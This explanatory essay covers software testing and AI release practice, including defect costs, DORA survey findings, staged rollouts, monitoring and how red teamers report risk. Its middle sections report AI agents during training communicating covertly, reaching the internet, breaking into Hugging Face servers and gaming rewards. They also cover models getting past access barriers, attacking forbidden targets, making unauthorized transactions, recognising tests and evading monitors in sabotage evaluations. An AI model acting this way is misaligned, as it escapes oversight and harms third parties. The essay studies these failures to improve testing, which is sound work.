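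The threefold increase for planning mistakes was the largest, and the only one that passed the researchers' statistical tests.

This is good evidence against a general rule of 100 times, but it doesn't show that late testing is harmless. The data stop before delivery, so they leave out repairs to products already in use. The typical project was also small, with six people working for about two months. All the teams used a method built around frequent reviews. Two of the researchers worked for the organization that developed it. The teams removed 44% of defects before coding began, and these early reviews may explain why few expensive flaws were left to find.

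Averages can also hide rare, expensive flaws. The researchers divided the time spent on each task by the number of defects fixed in it, so one severe flaw among many typing errors would hardly show in the average.

A fix that takes minutes can still delay a release by days. An engineer might correct the airline assistant's refund rule in ten minutes, but doing so the day before launch could mean repeating a week of tests.

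Other data are mixed. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM told a workshop that on large projects a defect cost 137 and 117 times as much, respectively, to fix after delivery as before, but they did not provide the data. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain less critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. On a missile defense system with a million lines of code, the cost of fixes rose only slowly during programming and testing. Boehm attributed this to a process that removed risks in the basic design first. This suggests that early testing is most valuable for design flaws.

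Finding flaws early also takes effort. ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* points out that people may be unwilling to read a requirements document but happy to try software that runs, and that some mistakes appear only when programmers combine the parts.

### When does early testing save time? An invented example

As a made-up example, suppose early testing takes half a week. A serious flaw takes half a week to fix if the team finds it early, and three weeks at the end.

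If *p* is the chance of such a flaw, a team that tests only at the end loses 3*p* weeks on average, while a team that tests early loses 0.5 + 0.5*p* weeks. Early testing therefore saves time on average when 3*p* > 0.5 + 0.5*p*, or when *p* is above 0.2.

| Chance of a serious flaw | Average delay with late testing only | Average delay with early testing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15 weeks | 0.53 weeks |
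| 20% | 0.6 weeks | 0.6 weeks |
| 50% | 1.5 weeks | 0.75 weeks |

In general, if early testing takes time *c*, a late repair takes *L* and an early repair takes *E*, early testing saves time when the chance of a serious flaw, *p*, is greater than *c*/(*L* − *E*). In the example, a late repair takes six times as long as an early one. If it took only three times as long, the chance of a flaw would have to exceed 50%. If it took 100 times as long, a chance of just over 1% would be enough. People who quote the 100-times figure can therefore justify almost any early test, but a team using a more realistic figure has to consider how likely a serious flaw is.

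A team with a fixed launch date cares about the worst possible delay as well as the average. If the chance of a flaw is 10%, early testing adds a quarter of a week to the average delay but cuts the worst possible delay from three weeks to one, a tradeoff many managers would accept.

The example assumes that the engineers wait while the testers work. If they can build something else in the meantime, early testing costs money but doesn't delay the release. The example also assumes that the team would otherwise find the flaw at the end and fix it before launch. If late tests would miss the flaw, or managers would ship anyway, early testing delays the release, and the benefit goes to the users who avoid the harm.

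### Do fast teams release worse software?

For more than a decade, DORA, a research program at Google Cloud, has surveyed people who build software. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. DORA found respondents through blog posts, emails, social media and referrals, and added a recruited panel to reach underrepresented groups. It also interviewed 78 people separately.

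DORA measures speed by how often a team releases changes, how long a finished change takes to reach users, and how quickly the team recovers from a failed release. It measures instability by the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned responses to an incident. In 2025, 24% of respondents said their changes reached users in less than a day, and 2% said theirs took more than six months.

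New Relic, which sells monitoring software, reports that the fastest group in the 2019 survey released changes 208 times as often as the slowest, and that its releases failed one-seventh as often. The *State Of Dev Ops Report* page on Martin Fowler's website lists failure rates of under 15% for the fastest teams and 46–60% for the slowest.

DORA sorted the teams in its 2025 survey into seven groups. Two of them, with 40% of respondents, were both fast and stable, which led DORA to call the trade-off between speed and stability a "myth". Another 15% of respondents were on stable but slower teams. The word "myth" slightly overstates the finding, because the fast teams show that a company can have both, but not that a slow team would stay stable if it hurried.

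Skilled engineers, good automated tests and simple products all make releases both faster and safer, so they could explain much of the pattern. DORA adjusts for the differences it has measured, but no survey can measure everything that matters. The same person also reports both a team's speed and its failures, and people can be badly wrong about their own work. DORA cites a METR experiment in which AI tools slowed developers by 19%, yet the developers believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient.

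### Does approval by an outside board help?

Many companies require a senior manager or a board outside the team to approve each software change. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that such approval is associated with slower delivery, and that the researchers found no evidence of fewer failed changes. According to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, an earlier book by three of DORA's researchers (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) concluded that outside approval was worse than having no approval process.

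According to DORA, teams save up changes when approval is slow, which makes each release larger and the cause of a failure harder to find. Approvers far from the work may also not understand the changes. DORA recommends review by a colleague, automated tests and extra scrutiny for high-risk changes.

The book's conclusion is stronger than a correlation can support. Companies with fragile or dangerous systems have more reason to set up a board, and without one they might have had even more failures. DORA also says that companies often add approvals after something goes wrong, so failures may lead to boards as well as result from them.

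The finding is also about routine changes. DORA still wants boards to weigh in when a company has to choose between speed and business risk, and releasing a new AI model often involves that choice. An outside evaluator such as METR also differs from most boards because it runs its own tests.

### Has AI-assisted coding changed the answer?

In DORA's 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI use was associated with an estimated 1.5% drop in delivery speed and a 7.2% rise in instability. By 2025, 90% of respondents used AI at work, for a median of two hours a day (RedMonk, 2025). That year, AI use was associated with faster delivery but still with more instability.

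DORA found that instability did as much damage to products, and to the people building them, where AI use was high as where it was lower. It was testing some developers' argument that failures matter less if AI also helps to fix them quickly. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he was not surprised that speed had improved first, because there is always pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

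DORA's 2026 report on the returns from AI coding describes a dip in productivity in the first one to three months, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). @IT's *Was Generative AI a Failure?* (2026, in Japanese) explains that testing and approval become the bottleneck when programmers produce code much faster.

Work records suggest the same thing. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied more than 700 software companies from 2021 to March 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. After a company introduced AI coding agents, its programmers produced 30% more lines of code, but the number of releases did not rise by a statistically significant amount. The time from submitting a change to merging it grew by 49%, and the share of changes that reviewers sent back nearly doubled.

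Spotify's developers used AI to more than double the number of changes they merged each month, which led the company to review its testing and its ability to undo changes, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). If writing code takes less time and checking it takes more, a company gains less from hurrying its programmers and more from sending testers fewer flaws.

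### What carries over to AI products?

Much of an AI product is ordinary software. The evidence applies fairly well to how the airline assistant connects to the booking records and whether it can issue refunds, because other parts of the product depend on these choices.

Early testing saves little repair time when the problem is in the assistant's instructions or filters, which are easy to change at any time. For example, OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's standing instructions within days of releasing an update that made the model overly flattering. However, a late change still means testing again.

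Retraining a model is much more expensive. The developer has to correct the examples or reward signals, train again and repeat the safety tests, and the new version may have new faults. When Anthropic found exercises that rewarded its model for guessing passwords, it could remove them from later training runs. Training the habit out of a finished model would probably have been harder. But there don't seem to be public figures comparing the cost of early and late repairs to a model, so applying Boehm's ratio to such repairs would be unsupported.

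Later training can also undo an early result. Suppose that in the invented example the flaw returns after half of the early fixes, and the team then needs the full three weeks to fix it. Early testing, including fixes, now takes 0.5 + 2*p* weeks on average, so it saves time only if *p*, the chance of a flaw, is above 50% instead of 20%.

DORA's measures also miss much of what ethics testers look for. An assistant that slowly makes some customers dependent on it might never need an urgent repair, so a team could score well on speed and stability while its product harms those customers.

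Early checks are most likely to save time when they examine things that later training won't change, such as the reward signals. Before OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings, a reviewer could have asked whether the ratings would also reward flattery. Discussing this would have taken a short meeting, and the team could have planned a test for sycophancy before it had a model to test.

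## How can testing keep pace with frequent releases?

A company that releases a new version every two weeks cannot test each one for four weeks. It can run automated tests on every version and reserve its testers' time for the changes most likely to cause harm. Some testing can also start before a version is finished, and some has to continue after release.

### Listing threats during design

Before anyone writes code, a team can list the ways a product might cause harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues draw on more than 80 operations that Microsoft's red team had carried out on over 100 AI products by October 2024. They recommend starting with the harm and working backwards to its possible causes. For the airline's assistant, the harm might be that a stranger sees a customer's bookings. The cause could be an email with a hidden instruction, a caller who pretends to be the customer, or an ordinary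 security flaw in old software. Teams can easily overlook ordinary flaws when they focus on the AI. In one Microsoft operation, the weakness in a video-processing product was an outdated component unrelated to the model.

Testers can also use the list to decide which tests to skip. For example, small models often cannot read instructions in an unusual encoding, so testing whether a small model obeys them is probably a waste of time.

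For Astra, OpenAI described several cybersecurity disasters, such as an intrusion into international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. It then assessed whether the model would reduce the skill, time or money an attacker needs. It also considered harm the model might do without a malicious user.

A few people could write such a list for a small product in an afternoon. But it will contain only the threats they think of, and some of what AI agents did at OpenAI in 2026 would have been hard to predict.

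### Testing versions during training

On May 12, 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training could not find a file, so it left a note in a shared software store asking other agents for it. The agents were supposed to work separately and, in many exercises, without internet access. Two weeks later, an agent got onto the internet. An internal team noticed both problems in late May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who dealt with an outage of the store in early July did not realize how significant the agents' communication was.

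OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed its cybersecurity tests. Within days, agents found new ways to communicate and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to the tests. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Afterwards, OpenAI used software to review the reasoning its models had written during training. In one training run used to produce the main model involved, attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common over time. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that training sometimes rewarded these attempts. For example, one agent broke into the storage that held a program it was supposed to recreate, copied the program and received a reward.

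If OpenAI had tracked this behavior in intermediate versions, it might have seen the trend before the break-in. This is partly hindsight, because the company had tuned its software to find behavior it already knew about. But Axios quotes OpenAI admitting that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

Testing throughout training takes computing power, and someone has to read the results and act on them. It also misses problems that appear only after later training or after a product team connects the model to customer records.

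Agents used by a developer's own employees can do damage before any customer has access to them. After the incident, OpenAI began requiring models to pass alignment tests before employees could use them widely. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters its new safeguards were not a reaction to Hugging Face specifically. OpenAI had also concluded that Astra posed a critical cybersecurity risk. Its description of the testing requirement doesn't give a pass mark, so outsiders cannot judge how strict it is.

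Other developers need a similar checkpoint, such as the 24-hour review that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic and Meta have said their models hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

### Regression tests on every change

Whenever a team fixes a failure, it can add that failure to its regression tests. Without these tests, people tend to assume that old problems stay fixed. One red teamer told Ren and colleagues that a manager had told him to use his imagination, because engineers would already have fixed any attack described online.

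These tests cost little to run, but a team has to interpret the results carefully because a model's answers vary. Suppose an old failure has returned and now appears in 10% of conversations. A single try would miss it nine times out of ten, and the team would need 29 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

False alarms can also block harmless updates. If a set has 500 tests and each one independently fails by chance 1% of the time, requiring every test to pass would block more than 99% of harmless updates. A team can instead compare the new version's failure rate with the old one's and keep absolute rules for the worst failures, such as leaked bookings.

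When OpenAI repeated earlier attacks on Astra and its safeguards, it found no material regressions. It also tested Astra on a fixed set of prompts that attack software had written to defeat older OpenAI models. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison favors Astra because the prompts targeted its predecessors and Astra had trained against similar ones. To make the test fairer, OpenAI took half of the prompts from attack software that it had not used in training.

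A company can also test models by replaying past work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' records and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write the next step, while another model simulated the tools. Monitoring software flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting stored data without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that looked only at the total would miss that Astra got more flags for searching for passwords and other credentials.

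Replays show how a new version handles past requests, so they provide little evidence about a feature that nobody has used yet. Automated tests can also give wrong results. OpenAI corrected some of Astra's health scores 19 days after release because it had set up the tests incorrectly.

### Automated red teaming

Automated attack tools search for failures that the regression set doesn't yet cover. PyRIT, a free tool from Microsoft, can write many variations of a prompt, hold a conversation with the target model and score its answers. It can also repeat an attack many times to estimate how often the attack works. Microsoft adopted PyRIT because it had too many products to test entirely by hand.

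OpenAI's attackers could see Astra's private reasoning and the rules behind its safeguards, which made weaknesses easier to find. One part of the search for weaknesses took about 200,000 hours of computing on A100 chips, equivalent to 23 years on one chip, excluding the attackers' own computing. The search turned up new ways to get help with developing attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private red teams, using both people and software, found no attack that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious attack.

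Automated attackers can help with ethics testing too. OpenAI uses simulated users that hold long conversations with a model about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. They respond to what the model says, and the test scores each of the model's replies. This can reveal failures that develop as the conversation goes on.

Of the 15 red teamers in the main study by Ren and colleagues, 11 had high hopes for automation but did not rely on the available tools, which they called inaccurate, poor performers or unsuited to their needs. One said that people still had to review some content because recognizing harm often required human thinking.

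A few did find narrower uses. One red teamer had ChatGPT write many versions of a false story to test how a system handled a flood of misinformation, and the whole team adopted the method. The study came out in 2025, and the tools have improved since. But most product teams lack the resources for a search like OpenAI's, and an automated attacker still finds only failures that its scoring method can detect.

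### Testing by people

Microsoft found that a language model can reliably spot hate speech or explicit sexual content, but is less reliable at judging answers about medicine or cybersecurity. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore asked specialists to assess some results. They also tested how chatbots respond to people in distress, including someone who has lost a loved one or talks about self-harm. Experts in psychology, sociology and medicine are helping Microsoft write guidelines on acceptable responses.

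People can also notice patterns that appear only across many answers. To look for gender bias in an image generator, Microsoft's testers asked for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss without mentioning gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labeled the results by hand, because one picture of a female secretary would not have been evidence of bias.

Human testing is slow and can expose testers to a lot of disturbing material. Microsoft recommends letting testers step away when they need to and supporting their mental health. A team that releases every two weeks probably cannot do extensive human testing each time, so it has to decide which changes need it.

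One round of testing may also not be enough. Microsoft alternated between attacking its Phi-3 models and repairing them, since a repair can introduce a new problem. Its testers advise against expecting this work ever to be finished. The practical aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker.

### When do good scores mean less?

A test loses value once developers use it in training, because the model may learn to pass it without learning to behave well elsewhere. OpenAI therefore built some of Astra's alignment tests after training ended. In one, the model meets a barrier, such as a message denying it access. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

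Tests can also contain accidental clues to their answers. OpenAI retired a biology test partly because some intermediate versions of its models had learned from a label in the software that exactly one of the five options was correct.

Models may also detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage. In 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo said that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given this awareness and the short testing window.

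OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier target that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did.

The UK AI Security Institute used a simulated hacking task in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. Astra often suspected that the task was a simulation, so it might behave better outside one. Still, a score of zero on one test is weak evidence about the next, so a company should not approve a model based on a single test.

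### Three updates to one assistant

Suppose the airline plans three updates to its assistant: a warmer tone, then a new underlying model, and finally the ability to change bookings and issue refunds. The table lists suggested tests for each.

| | New wording | New model | Power over accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threat list** | Check that it still applies | Add what the new model can do | Write a new one |
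| **Regression tests** | All | All | All, plus tests of each new action |
| **Automated attacks** | Short run | Full search | Full search, using dummy accounts |
| **Testing by people** | One person compares old and new answers | Several days, with specialists | Several days, with fraud and security staff |
| **First release** | A few customers for a day | A few customers for a week or more | An employee approves every action |

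New wording usually needs the least testing, but the team should consider how it could change the assistant's behavior. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks it had designed to provoke mistakes. When it gave GPT-5.6 Sol a written policy on when to ask for the user's approval, unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. A careless edit to such a policy could presumably raise the rate, so any change to instructions about permission deserves more than a quick check. The warmer tone could also change how the assistant treats a grieving customer, so that conversation belongs in the regression set.

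Switching to a new model can change every answer at once. The new model may also be able to process attacks that its predecessor could not, so passing the old tests is not enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that larger Phi-3 models were generally better at following users' instructions. This skill makes a model more useful but may also make it easier to manipulate.

Developers also vary their testing with a model's abilities. OpenAI did not test GPT-6 Luna, its fastest and cheapest GPT-6 model, for the highest level of biological danger. Luna had scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the next level down. This is a sensible way to save time, as long as the easier tests measure the abilities that matter.

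Letting the assistant change customers' accounts needs the most care, even if the model and its instructions stay the same. A wrong answer about refunds may annoy a customer, but a wrong refund costs money, and a wrongly canceled flight can strand someone. Even with the approval policy, Astra made unauthorized transactions in 4.3% of OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests. The airline should therefore set firm limits in the booking software, such as a maximum refund, instead of relying on the model to follow instructions. It could let the assistant make easily reversed changes, such as switching seats, before letting it issue refunds.

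### Releasing in stages

The case for gradual release is that no test can cover everything real users will do, so some failures will appear only in use. A company that starts with a small group of users can learn from these failures while they affect few people.

When a company first releases a model, it can limit what the model does as well as who can use it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model would refuse advanced cybersecurity work at first, and OpenAI planned to loosen the limits for approved users in the following weeks. Large business customers also had to switch the model on themselves.

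An invented example shows how much a small first stage of a release can help. Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations a day, and a new version fails badly in one in 10,000. Monitoring detects one in ten of these failures, and the company needs two days to restore the old version.

| Share of conversations using the new version | Average time until monitoring notices a failure | Average failures by then | Further failures before the old version returns |
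|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 days | 10 | 2 |
| 10% | 1 day | 10 | 20 |
| 100% | 2.4 hours | 10 | 200 |

The average number of failures before the company notices is the same in every row. Starting small reduces the harm done while the company is responding. The company needs better monitoring to reduce the harm done before it notices. If monitoring detected half of the failures, an average of only two would occur by the time it detected one.

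A small stage also has to last longer. In this example, the company would have only a 26% chance of noticing the problem in three days at 1%, compared with 95% in three days at 10%. OpenAI planned a few days for Astra's first stage, with a limited set of organizations, so that stage could reveal the model's common problems but probably not its rare ones.

The first users may also differ from later ones. Businesses that volunteer to try a model are likely to have technical staff and clear tasks, so their use may reveal little about how it responds to a lonely teenager. Harm such as emotional dependence can take months to develop, longer than most staged rollouts last.

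### Monitoring and rollback

When Astra uses tools, OpenAI has software that checks the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorized behavior. The software can pause or end the conversation if it finds something serious. OpenAI says this monitoring takes significant computing power, and the company's safety checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

The software runs alongside the model, so some damage may happen before it can act. It also cannot pause certain requests from outside developers' programs, because these requests lack the identifiers needed to link them into one conversation.

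Monitoring may become harder as models improve. When researchers told models to write their reasoning in a particular way, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases where its reasoning was of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with this much control over its reasoning could leave out evidence of misbehavior. OpenAI also instructed Astra to sabotage simulated company systems without getting caught. A specialized monitor that could see both reasoning and actions caught nearly all the sabotage, but the company's regular system sometimes failed to give it the most urgent rating, which alerts the security team immediately.

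Monitoring helps only if people respond quickly. In July, OpenAI's security alert came eight days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior. If its teams cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that an urgent alert is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the work.

A product team can prepare in a similar way. Before the release, the airline could decide to stop the assistant from issuing refunds if refunds reach twice their usual rate. The airline should also keep the previous version ready and practice switching back to it. A rollback brings back the old version's flaws, though. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, the version it restored had a milder form of the same problem.

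### When does gradual release fail?

Learning from users is reasonable when failures are small, visible and reversible. It is a poor way to find out whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon, because the first failure could kill many people. For dangers like this, the developer has to rely on tests and restrictions before the first stage of release.

Smaller failures can be irreversible too. The airline can take back a mistaken refund, but it can't undo showing a customer's travel plans to a stranger. Gradual release may also be unfair to the first users, who bear more of the risk and may not know that they have a new version. A company has a stronger case for it if it tells them and lets them refuse.

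Open-weight models are the hardest case because a developer cannot recall them. The developer can remove the official download but not the copies on other people's computers, and it cannot monitor how people use those copies or make them install a safer version. Users can also train the safeguards out.

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can offer the model only through its own servers, where it can watch for problems and withdraw access. It should also test a version without safeguards, since somebody will probably make one. OpenAI does this for some biological dangers, using a version of Astra not trained to refuse requests. Once the weights are public, the developer can do little about a failure that appears months later except warn people and publish a better version.

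## How should red teamers report risk to the people who decide?

A red teamer who finds a serious flaw shortly before a launch has to tell a manager what could happen, how likely it is and what to do about it. If the manager misunderstands, the company may release a dangerous product or delay a safe one.

There is little direct evidence on how best to report red-team findings to managers, and no controlled experiment seems to have compared different ways of doing it. Researchers have tested how members of the public read risk charts and have interviewed people about what persuades companies to act. Most of the remaining evidence is practitioners' advice.

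### What to agree on before testing

In cybersecurity, testers and their host organization usually write rules of engagement before the first attack. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI red teams do the same. The rules cover which attackers to imitate, what testers must not do, what evidence the host wants, and when each side will report, fix and publish a flaw. None of the 99 AI red-teaming papers the researchers considered described this stage, though some teams may have gone through it without writing about it.

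The rules should also set severity levels, the conditions for release and the name of the person who decides. It is easier to agree on these before testing, when nobody knows which answer would delay the launch. The airline with the customer-service assistant might use levels like these:

| Level | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| **Critical** | Strangers would probably see the bookings of ten or more customers a month | Tell the decision-maker the same day, and fix the flaw or remove the feature before release |
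| **Serious** | The assistant gives wrong advice about flying with a heart condition | Fix it before release, or ask the decision-maker to accept the risk in writing |
| **Moderate** | Replies to complaints are ruder in Spanish than in English | Fix it within two updates |
| **Minor** | The assistant apologizes twice in one message | Record it |

A tester who finds a critical flaw on the second day of a ten-day test should report it that day, so that engineers have eight more days to work on it. The first message can be short, but it should cover what happened, how many times the tester has repeated it, what is still unknown and when the next update will come. If a second tester can check the result within an hour or two, they should do so before the message is sent, because a false alarm wastes engineers' time and makes them slower to respond to the next warning.

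### What belongs in a finding?

In a complete finding, testers state who could be harmed, how, under what conditions and how often. They also state how certain they are, what the cheapest adequate fix is and what risk would remain after it.

In an invented example, anyone can ask the chat assistant on an airline's website about a booking. The assistant is supposed to ask for an email address and a booking number, but a stranger who knows only the customer's email address can sometimes get it to skip the booking number. Testers tried this 400 times with dummy accounts, and the assistant disclosed the booking six times.

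| Part of the finding | What the testers write |
|---|---|
| **Who** | Any customer whose email address a stranger knows, even one who has never used the assistant |
| **How** | The stranger learns the customer's phone number and travel dates, which could help a stalker or a burglar |
| **Conditions** | The attack works from the public website and needs no technical skill |
| **How often** | 6 of 400 attacks, or 1.5%. At 20,000 comparable attacks a month, about 300 disclosures |
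| **How certain** | The 95% interval is 0.7% to 3.2%, or roughly 140 to 650 disclosures a month |
| **Cheapest adequate fix** | The booking system sends no record until the email address and booking number match. This takes five days, including new tests |
| **Residual risk** | A stranger who has both the email address and the booking number can still see the booking |

A fix is adequate if it meets the release condition. Adding a stricter line to the assistant's instructions would take an hour, but the attack works by getting the model to ignore its instructions. Red teamers may need an engineer's help to estimate how much work a fix would take, and it is worth asking for. Several of the red teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed had to suggest improvements as well as find problems.

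The testers should then set out the choices:

| Choice | Expected disclosures in the first month | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Release now** | About 300 (140 to 650) | Harm to customers, and an exception to the airline's own rule |
| **Release without account lookup** | None by this route | Customers have to phone about their bookings |
| **Hold five days for the fix** | Fewer than 10, if new tests confirm it | A later launch |

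A manager may ask whether the airline could release now and install the fix five days later. The testers can use the same numbers to estimate that about 50 customers would lose their privacy in those five days, with a range of roughly 20 to 110.

The best choice here is probably to launch without account lookup and add it once the fix passes its tests. The testers should recommend this, but also describe the other choices fairly, because the manager may know things they don't, such as how many staff are available to answer the phone.

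Stating the delay in days fits how companies seem to make these decisions. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people at 13 companies for *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*. They reported that when companies weigh trade-offs, they discuss things like how long a team can work on a problem and never put an explicit value on each side.

### How certain is 1.5%?

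If the testers tried another 400 attacks, they might see three leaks or ten. The interval in the finding shows how much chance alone could have affected the result. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of attacks and *z* is 1.96, Wilson's method puts the ends of the 95% interval at

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

This formula works better than the simpler textbook one when failures are few. For *p* = 0.015 and *n* = 400, it gives bounds of 0.7% and 3.2%.

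More testing would narrow the interval only slowly. If the testers ran 1,600 attacks and found 24 leaks, the interval would be 1.0% to 2.2%, or about 200 to 440 disclosures a month. Even 200 is far above the airline's limit of ten, so the testers would do better to spend the time on the fix.

The interval leaves out other uncertainties, which may be larger. For example, the figure of 20,000 attacks a month is a forecast. If the real number is 5,000, the airline should expect 75 disclosures a month, and if it is 50,000, it should expect 750.

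The average can also hide one very effective attack. Suppose the testers tried ten excuses 40 times each, and all six leaks came from the same excuse, such as a claim to be at the gate and about to miss a flight. That excuse worked 15% of the time. Once attackers share it, 20,000 attempts using it could produce 3,000 disclosures. Testers should therefore report results for each kind of attack as well as the total.

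A result of zero needs an interval too. If the testers had found no leaks in 300 attacks, they should still have reported that the rate could be about 1%, or 200 disclosures a month, rather than that the assistant does not leak bookings.

Readers also need to know what the testers were looking for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that the harms testers found depended about as much on the type of risk named in their instructions as on the choice of model. If the airline's testers looked only for leaks, the lack of dangerous medical advice in their results is very weak evidence that the system won't give any. The paper recommends publishing the instructions, or at least describing them if the exact wording could help attackers.

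### One finding for three readers

An engineer has to reproduce the flaw, a product manager has to replan the launch, and an executive has to decide whether the company can live with the risk. They need different details, so the testers might write three versions. The engineer's version could read:

> A stranger who knows a customer's email address can sometimes see the booking without giving the booking number. This worked in 6 of 400 attempts, using four different excuses. The booking system sends the full record to the assistant before anyone has checked the number. We recommend changing it to send nothing until the email address and number match, because a stricter instruction to the assistant won't be enough. We attach the six conversations, the model version and settings, and a script that repeats the attacks.

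The product manager's version could leave out most of the mechanism:

> The assistant can show a customer's travel plans to a stranger. We expect about 300 cases a month, with a plausible range of 140 to 650. Our release condition is fewer than 10. You can launch on Thursday without account lookup, or launch everything on Tuesday after a fix. We recommend launching on Thursday and adding lookup when the fix passes. Until then, customers will have to phone about their bookings.

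The executive's version can be shorter still:

> If we launch the full assistant on Thursday, strangers will probably see the travel plans of about 300 customers in the first month, and possibly more than 600. We recommend leaving out account lookup until we fix this, which should take five days. Launching with account lookup would break our release condition, so we would need a written exception from you by noon on Wednesday.

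All three versions give the same estimate. The executive's version has less detail, but its warning is just as serious. It also gives the number of people affected, which is easier to picture than 1.5% of attacks. Words such as "rare" or "unlikely" are a poor substitute for numbers because readers interpret them very differently.

### What an attack success rate leaves out

Managers often want one number, such as the attack success rate, that they can compare with last month's or a competitor's. But Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of this rate are meaningless.

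Studies count an attack's success differently. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack collected 392 answers to each harmful request and was counted as successful if the best one was harmful, while the older attack collected one answer. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

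They then tried simple repetition, sending each ordinary harmful request 50 times to an older model, Llama 2, set to give highly varied answers. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. In another study, the best of 17 sophisticated attacks had a reported success rate of 88% on the same model, though the two studies judged success slightly differently.

The airline's 1.5% is the success rate for a single attempt. If attempts are independent, a stalker who makes 100 of them on one person's booking has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The testers should report this figure too, because limiting repeated attempts might be an easy partial fix.

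The choice of requests also affects the score, because a model can get a bad score for being helpful if the test includes requests that are fine to answer. One set of supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity and found that answering would clearly break the rules in only one case.

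Finally, the software that judges the answers makes mistakes. If the true success rate is *α*, and the software flags a share *t* of real successes and a share *f* of harmless answers, the reported rate will average

*tα* + *f*(1 − *α*).

In one example, two systems each fail half the time, and the software judges both with 80% accuracy. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, so it reports a failure rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other.

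False alarms matter most when failures are rare. Suppose the software catches every real leak from the airline's assistant but also flags 1% of harmless conversations. If the assistant leaks in 0.5% of conversations, the measured rate would be about 1.5%, and two out of three reported leaks would be false. With only six flagged conversations, a person should read them all.

### Severity scores and risk matrices

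A decision-maker who is told that testers found 30 flaws also needs to know which ones to discuss first. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 to a flaw that lets an attacker reach a company's internal network, and 4.8 to leftover code that makes repairs harder, yet each would add one to a count of flaws. When the study weighted 17 types of flaw by severity and by how many models produced them, 11 types made up about 80% of the risk. That helps a little with setting priorities, but 11 types are still nearly two-thirds of the list.

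Those scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which many security teams use. It combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much damage the flaw does to the confidentiality, accuracy or availability of data. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) warns that organizations interpret the criteria differently and so give the same flaw different scores. Under version 3.1, the airline's leak scores 7.5 ("high") if the scorer rates the loss of confidentiality as high, but 5.3 ("medium") if the scorer rates it as low because each attack exposes only one booking. Neither score accounts for the 300 customers.

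CVSS is a starting point for rating a security flaw, but it has no category for an assistant that answers a grieving customer cruelly. Many companies therefore use a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. Each cell has a rating, often colored from green to red.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. Very different risks can end up in the same cell, and a smaller risk can get a higher rating than a larger one. If severe risks tend to be unlikely and mild ones likely, a matrix can be "worse than useless", ranking risks less accurately than random choice would. The blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that this relationship between severity and likelihood is quite common.

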